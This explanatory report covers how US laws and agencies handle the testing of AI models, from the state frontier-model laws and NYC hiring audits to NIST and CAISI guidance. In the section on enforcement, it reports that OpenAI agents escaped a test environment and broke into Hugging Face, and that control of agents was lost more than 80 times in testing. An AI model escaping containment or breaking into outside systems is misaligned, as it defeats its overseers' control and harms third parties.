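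Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The second act repealed the entire original text and replaced it with a version close to California's law. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept some of New York's own provisions.

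Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That is a fair objection to the ban on unreasonable risk, because a developer could not have known in advance how much risk a court would consider unreasonable, and no accepted test could have shown this. The objection does not fit the duty to keep test records, which was one of the more specific parts of the bill.

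Others objected to detailed rules in general. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument is strong against writing a particular benchmark into a statute, since a test that was hard when legislators chose it might be useless two years later. It is weaker against the clauses that California and New York removed, because a duty to describe or record whatever tests a company uses would stay current as the tests changed.

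An essay in City Journal (2025) argued that models were the wrong thing for the original New York bill to regulate. It said the real danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lies in access to the materials, and that the bill risked creating a bureaucratic burden. But controls on materials do not stop cyberattacks, which the laws also cover, because those need only a computer.

Critics of the final laws say that removing the audits left nobody to check whether companies keep their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The NYU Stern Center attributes the loss of New York's audit to months of negotiation in which industry had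 heavy influence. Hochul's memorandum and the center's account could both be right, since companies may have lobbied for changes that the governor also thought sensible.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California and New York had dropped this check. Not all the companies opposed the Illinois law. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, from MultiState, reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism".

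The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor each year. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The section "What do outside evaluators and auditors add?" discusses whether these limits make an auditor independent enough.

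The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the developer to follow the framework, publish transparency reports and summarise internal assessments. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods.

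The section does not require the auditor to test a model. For the company with the 200 questions, an auditor would confirm that it had asked all 200, scored the answers properly and followed its rule about the chief executive. The auditor would not have to say whether 200 questions were enough. But the section includes the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have grounds to ask whether the company's public claims went beyond its evidence. How much the audits reveal about testing may depend on how closely auditors examine those claims.

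The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Illinois likewise gets no power to declare a model good or bad. But AI developers' disclosures are harder to compare than public companies' accounts. Public companies must follow common accounting rules, while AI developers write their own frameworks, so two clean audits could cover very different amounts of testing.

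The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the finished report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer makes the redactions and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. If the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency asks for access to the report, the Senate's text entitles them to see it "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected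 that officials might sometimes obtain one, but the audit section gives them no right to it. Only the developer has to keep the full report, for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years after that.

This arrangement weakens the check on dangerous-capability tests, where it matters most. Companies are especially likely to redact the details of these tests, often for good reason, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone make a weapon. That risk justifies withholding the details from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from the officials who enforce the act.

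### Penalties and enforcement so far

Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million each. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as a large developer. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each violation after the first. In Illinois, too, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins. Neither New York nor Illinois can bring a case until its law takes effect in January.

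The penalty clauses in the California and New York laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, but those clauses set no fine for breaking these rules.

California's attorney general may learn of violations from employees. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed that the company had skipped a promised test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

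In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), from the technology site Intelligibberish, the group argued that a "high" rating in any category obliged OpenAI to report on its safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that the company had not produced that report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 and other laws on frontier safety.

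The dispute was over how to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote and can change. If the framework had not mentioned such a report, the Midas Project could not have made this kind of complaint. The accusation remains unproven, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

California's largest case against an AI developer so far seems to rest on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. Neither that page nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The case could still involve the act, because the unfair competition law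 covers "unlawful" business practices and plaintiffs can use it to enforce other statutes.

Several of Bonta's allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

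Bonta does not explain his choice of law in the complaint's introduction, but he may have chosen it for the remedies. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties.

The incident also fits SB 53 poorly. OpenAI was using experimental models internally, so it owed no transparency report on them. No one is known to have died or been injured, which leaves only the fourth kind of critical safety incident, deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. The state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that this made a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. Bonta can argue more simply under nuisance law that OpenAI's testing endangered the public.

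## Where does US law require a specific test?

US law requires specific tests mainly for particular uses of AI, such as reading a medical scan or choosing whom to interview. Before a company can sell software that finds strokes on brain scans, it usually has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the software works. A company offering a general chatbot does not need this review, even if some customers upload brain scans to it.

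These rules vary widely in legal force. Federal statutes cover medical devices and major weapons, a New York City law covers hiring tools, and a White House memo covers federal agencies' own use of AI. Bank regulators offer only advice. Hardly any of these rules set a score that a system must reach.

### Medical devices

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA authority, with some exceptions, over software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker runs the tests or pays for them, and FDA staff review the results.

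The proof a maker must provide depends on the device's route to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most AI devices instead go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor. Many of the lowest-risk devices need no review at all.

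A 510(k) review compares a new device with an older one, so a stroke detector that missed far more strokes than the older device would probably fail. There is no general pass mark. A maker whose evidence for a particular use falls short cannot legally sell the device for that use.

AI devices are awkward to regulate this way because their makers keep retraining them, and a significant change normally needs a new review. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve some changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the application. Once the FDA approves it, the maker can make the covered changes without a new application, though other changes still need one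 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Suppose the maker of the stroke detector plans to retrain it every year on images from new brands of scanner. In its plan, the maker might commit to testing each version on a fixed set of scans it has never used for training, and to releasing only versions that find at least 92% of the strokes. The maker would need to go back to the FDA if it wanted the software to look for tumours as well.

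The guidance is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, so a maker may propose a different kind of plan. But the FDA must agree to any plan before the maker can rely on it. In this example, the maker chooses its own threshold, as frontier developers do under the state laws. Unlike the states, the FDA can reject a threshold it considers too low.

### Banks

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve letter that had shaped banks' model testing since 2011. The new guidance covers statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

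Banks test the models themselves or hire others to do so. The guidance advises them to examine whether a model's design suits its purpose, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 5% do, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model. Banks set their own limits for acceptable error.

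The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. These experts can be the bank's own employees. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use.

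A bank will not face "supervisory criticism" for ignoring this advice, so in effect regulators cannot penalise it just for skipping a test. They can still act if the bank's handling of models breaks another law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect banks to use their general risk controls for them instead. As a result, the most detailed advice covers conventional credit models, whose errors bankers have measured for decades, but not AI agents that answer customers' complaints.

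The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They were still planning that request on 9 July, according to the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual because it prescribes an exact calculation. The law bans the use of an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city has enforced this ban since July 2023. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

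The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interviewer's can therefore avoid the audit.

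For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of the group that the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 0.20 and 0.15, and the impact ratio for women is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Federal employment guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 has no such threshold.

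A smaller employer's tool might select 20 of 100 men and 3 of 20 women. The rates are again 0.20 and 0.15, with a ratio of 0.75, but the evidence of bias is far weaker. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 1.00, compared with only 0.755 at the larger employer.

Chance could easily explain the smaller employer's figures. If a tool gave every applicant a 20% chance, it would select three or fewer of 20 women about 41% of the time, but it would select 150 or fewer of 1,000 women less than once in 10,000 times. By a standard calculation, the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.62 to 0.91 at the larger employer and 0.25 to 2.29 at the smaller one. The smaller employer's range is compatible with severe bias against women, no bias, or severe bias against men.

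The city does not require auditors to calculate such a range, but employers must publish the number of applicants in each group, so a reader who knows some statistics can calculate it. An employer with too little data for a "statistically significant" audit may use other employers' records if it contributes its own or has never used the tool. It may also use test data, meaning any data that does not come from real use of the tool. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the department says it has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data.

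The department's own example, a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", shows the problem. One group consists of four men, three of whom scored above the median. That ties the group for the highest rate, so its ratio is 1.00. If only two had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%. The exclusion depends on a group's share of the data, not its size, so an auditor with data on 50,000 applicants could leave out a group of 900, which is large enough to give a fairly precise ratio. The employer would still have to publish that group's size and selection rate.

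A bad result has no direct consequence under Local Law 144, which the department says "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws prohibit discrimination and the published figure might help someone bring a claim. The fines, up to $1,500 per violation per day, are for breaking the city's rules on audits and notices.

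### What the hiring audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits they could find, although an industry report had found that more than 98% used software to track applicants.

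That gap does not prove widespread lawbreaking, because some tracking software makes no automated decisions, some companies do not hire in New York, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) had already found so few audits that it introduced the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

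In 83% of the published audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor had to leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these omissions could affect the results. If the sex of x applicants is unknown, the true selection rate for women lies between the rate if all x were women the tool rejected and the rate if all x were women it selected.

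The larger employer's tool might also have assessed 250 people whose sex it did not record. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 12% (150/1,250) to 32% (400/1,250). With the men's rate held at 20%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.60. Among the audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 by the same calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

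About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group whatever the real tool does, so such an audit can't show whether the tool is biased.

An audit that uses real data can still be misleading if its calculation does not match how an employer uses the tool. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer might interview only the top 5%. Two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while one had very few people near the top, and the audit would not show that difference.

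The city also did little to check whether employers complied. New York's state comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

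The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations and will sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained a larger budget and a new data-analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list the hiring tools they use. But better enforcement alone would not fix the rules, which allow random test data and set no pass mark.

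### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and to assess the systems' impact every year. Following NIST's voluntary risk framework, which the next section covers, would have counted in a company's favor under the law.

That law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law was due to start. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

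Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation and gives the people affected certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The same article notes that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay the law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law drops the earlier act's annual impact assessments and duty of care. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado has moved towards disclosure, which is also the approach of the frontier-model laws.

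### Federal agencies

The White House budget office's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It does not bind the companies that supply them. The strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An example would be a system that helps decide who receives a benefit.

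The memo gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems. They had to test each system before use in a way that reflected the results they expected in the real world. They also had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and the quality of its data, have someone who had not worked on the system review it, and monitor the system afterwards. If a supplier would not share its code or data, the agency could test the system by sending it queries and studying the replies.

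Each agency decides whether a system's benefits justify its risks, so no common pass mark exists. On paper, an agency that skips the practices must stop using the system. However, its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. Small pilot projects can also be exempt.

A later memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers large language models that agencies buy. It carries out President Trump's order that such models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must put these principles into contracts and ask suppliers for documents such as system cards and acceptable-use policies. The memo does not name a benchmark for neutrality, so two agencies could judge the same model differently.

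### The military

A federal statute (section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code) requires operational testing for major weapons programmes, which means trying the system under realistic combat conditions. The Defense Department may not go beyond a small initial production run until it has completed these tests. Computer simulation alone does not count, and the contractor's employees may not help conduct the tests except in roles they would also have in combat.

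The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation then reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. The statute requires the department to finish the tests, but officials can still go ahead with a weapon that did badly, as long as they and Congress have the unfavourable report.

Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023, adds requirements for autonomous weapons. The weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and developers must test them again after changes. Some types also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive sets no maximum error rate.

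The statute covers only major weapons programmes, so it does not apply to an office chatbot. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth aimed to make the latest commercial models available to the department within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for anything like an operational test.

### What frontier-model laws lack

The rules for particular uses are often weak, but most of them cover four matters that the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois address barely or not at all.

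| Rules | Intended use | Data or conditions for the test | Who reviews or runs the tests | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | The maker states it, and the review depends on it | Should reflect the intended patients | FDA staff review the maker's evidence | The maker reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| Bank guidance (advice only) | The bank should state it | Should be relevant and of good quality | Objective experts, who may work for the bank | The bank should compare predictions with outcomes |
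| Local Law 144 | Hiring or promotion | Records of real use, with exceptions | An auditor with no financial stake in the employer or vendor | A new audit every year |
| Memo M-25-21 | The agency states it | Should reflect real-world results | Agency staff who did not work on the system | The agency monitors the system |
| Major weapons | Combat | Realistic combat conditions | Military testers, generally without the contractor | New tests after changes to autonomous weapons |
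| State frontier-model laws | The developer publishes it, but need not test for it | No rule | Illinois auditors check compliance from 2028, but need not test | The developer reports critical safety incidents |

Some of the gap is a political choice. A legislature could require an outside expert to review a frontier developer's tests, or let an official reject a weak threshold, without knowing how each customer will use the model. The section "What would a rigorous testing regime have to require?" covers those options. Requiring representative data is harder, because a tester has to know what the data should represent.

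### Models without one intended use

Testers can use a product's intended use to decide which people to include, what inputs to try and which errors matter. For the stroke detector, these are patients with suspected strokes, their brain scans, and strokes that the software misses or wrongly reports. A general chatbot has no comparable list, because people use it to write code, plan meals and discuss their symptoms, and a new use may appear without any change to the model.

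If a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank 200 applicants and interviews the top ten without reading the other applications, the chatbot is probably an automated hiring tool under New York City's rule, and the employer would need an audit. But the impact ratio would depend on the recruiter's prompt, the job, the cut-off and the version of the model, so the chatbot's developer could not have calculated it in advance. Gerchick and colleagues found a similar problem even with software built for hiring, where audits that pooled several employers' data often revealed little about any one employer.

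Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit, not the company that built the tool. M-25-21 likewise puts the duty on the agency that uses the system. Making the user responsible works reasonably well when the user is an organisation with a lawful purpose, records of its decisions and a regulator to answer to. It does not work for deliberate misuse, such as trying to make a pathogen, because the user will not commission an audit.

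The frontier-model laws therefore start from harms. A tester can turn one of them into a scenario by specifying the kind of person involved, the task, the tools and what counts as success. Hong and colleagues did this in a laboratory trial in which novices attempted the steps of producing a virus. A scenario serves much of the same purpose as an intended use, and a law could require developers to test specific scenarios.

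But scenarios lack some of what the sector rules rely on, such as the records of real applicants that an auditor in New York can use. Nobody has a representative sample of people planning a biological attack, so testers have to guess who they would be and how they would use the model. A good result in one scenario may not hold in another.

Testers also cannot easily check their predictions afterwards. A bank sees some of its borrowers default every month and can compare the number with its model's forecast. The catastrophes described in the state laws are so rare that a developer could badly underestimate the risk for years without any sign of error. Monitoring helps somewhat, but a developer can count only the attempts at misuse that it detects.

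## What do NIST and CAISI treat as a sound test?

NIST, the federal standards institute, advises testers to decide what they want to learn before they choose a test, to record how they ran it, and to claim no more than the result supports. It cannot make AI developers follow this advice, and none of its documents sets a score at which a model counts as safe. NIST's most detailed advice concerns automated benchmarks. Its guidance on deliberate misuse, the subject closest to the catastrophes the state laws address, is still in its second draft, from January 2025.

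NIST's AI centre, CAISI, also tests models. It has published several of its evaluations of Chinese models, so outsiders can compare how it tests models with how it advises others to test them.

### General principles

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and testing falls mainly under "Measure". An organisation first picks methods for measuring its most important risks, and writes down any risks it cannot or will not measure. It then tests the system for qualities such as reliability, security and fairness, in conditions like those of actual use. After release it keeps tracking the risks and checks whether its measurements are still useful. The framework recommends involving independent assessors or employees who did not build the system.

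This advice is easier to follow for a product with one intended use, such as stroke-detection software, than for a general chatbot. NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, helps somewhat. It lists 12 risks, including confident false statements and assistance with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions. It also warns that a good score on an exam written for people, such as a professional licensing test, does not guarantee that a model is reliable in that profession.

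AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse of AI models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page listing the institute's advice on advanced models, describes it as a set of best practices for developers of foundation models. In the second draft of AI 800-1, NIST tells developers to judge a model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology. A test showing only that a model can explain how a toxin works is weak evidence of marginal risk if a textbook explains it equally well.

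### The benchmark guidance, step by step

AI 800-2, the draft on automated benchmarks, is more practical. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. NIST groups the draft's practices into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

Suppose a software company wants to know whether a model can fix bugs in its billing system without help. That question is specific enough to guide the choice of test. "Which model is best at coding?" is too broad, because a model might be good at writing new programs but poor at repairing old ones.

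The company could then choose SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The tasks are similar, but the model may have seen the published fixes during training, and the company's own code may be older and worse documented. A set of 100 bugs that its programmers have already fixed would probably be a better test. NIST has started a programme that keeps its test data secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas. It will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

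To run the test, the company has to decide which version of the model to use, what tools to give it, how many attempts to allow and how much text it may process before the run stops. If the model reaches the text limit on half the bugs, the score reflects the limit as much as the model's ability. For agents, the company also has to decide on the scaffold and the sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science largely leaves these decisions to other documents, including AI 800-2.

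If the model fixes 70 of the 100 bugs, the company can report a 70% success rate on these bugs with these tools, along with the uncertainty in that figure. That result isn't enough to conclude that the model could do 70% of the work of the company's programmers.

Like the state laws, the draft leaves the most important choices to the tester. A developer could complete all three stages with an easy benchmark and a small computing budget. The developer also decides what score would be worrying and how to respond to it.

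CAISI asked commenters which of the draft's practices were already established and which were still emerging, so it does not seem to regard the method as settled. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed CAISI to research on how reliable agents are. An agent that fixes the same 70 bugs on every run and one that fixes a different 70 each time have the same average score, but a company could plan around only the first. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from civil rights groups, praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and suggested ways to expand it.

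Developers rely on red teaming and uplift studies for their claims about weapons, and these methods need their own guidance. NIST published a first draft of guidance on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### Which accuracy does a score measure?

AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), covers the statistics in more depth. It distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents.

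Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 questions. If a tester asks each question a thousand times, chance variation in the model's answers has almost no effect on the score, and the tester knows the benchmark accuracy very precisely. But another 200 questions of the same kind could easily give 77% or 83%, and repeating the original questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that separates the ability of the AI model from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form:

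log-odds that model *i* answers question *j* correctly = *a*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the model's ability and *u*ⱼ is how easy the question is. The method treats the *u* values as a random draw from a larger population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. Generalised accuracy is the model's average chance of success over that whole population, not just the questions in the benchmark.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three common benchmarks. NIST reports that in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It also identifies unusually hard questions, which can help testers find faulty ones.

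The extra precision depends on assuming that the questions resemble a random sample, which is doubtful for many benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, one of the three, contains only science questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. A model's generalised accuracy on GPQA Diamond therefore describes questions that would pass the same filter, not science questions in general. The section "How certain is a test result?" explains how to calculate and read the margins of error.

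### Legal weight and current status

Some state laws give NIST's guidance a little legal weight. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices. It does not make any NIST document compulsory, so a developer could say that it had read AI 800-2 and preferred another method.

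A federal agency could make a contract depend on a test that follows AI 800-2, even though no law requires the developer to run one. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | AI systems in general | Published January 2023 |
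| AI 600-1 | Generative AI | Published July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026; comments closed in March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis | Published February 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | First draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

NIST's list of the centre's announcements up to late November 2026 includes no final version of AI 800-1 or AI 800-2. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. Removing them would have little effect on the framework's advice about testing.

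### CAISI and its agreements

The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and by late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of its published work carries the name CAISI.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements, which covered testing before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

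Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can measure the models' full abilities. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. (The classified cyber benchmark described under "Does federal law require AI developers to test their models?" belongs to a separate framework.) NIST's announcement mentions voluntary improvements by companies, but it doesn't mention any power to delay a release.

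The public sees little of this work. The model evaluations on NIST's list from the past two years are all of Chinese models, although the reports include American models' scores for comparison. Outsiders generally cannot see which tasks CAISI used in its pre-release tests of American models, how hard it tried to bring out a model's abilities, or whether the developer fixed the problems it found. CAISI has good reason to keep the details of weapons tests secret, but it could publish the number of tasks, the computing budget and the version tested without revealing much.

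Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing reports. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, which *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites. In November an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad given the September assessment, but it fits CAISI's evaluations of American models better.

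The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has run the centre since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money.

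In October the data company Scale released DualChem through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out a month later. It covers hacking, mathematics, science, programming and safeguards, while CAISI's later reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 concentrate on hacking.

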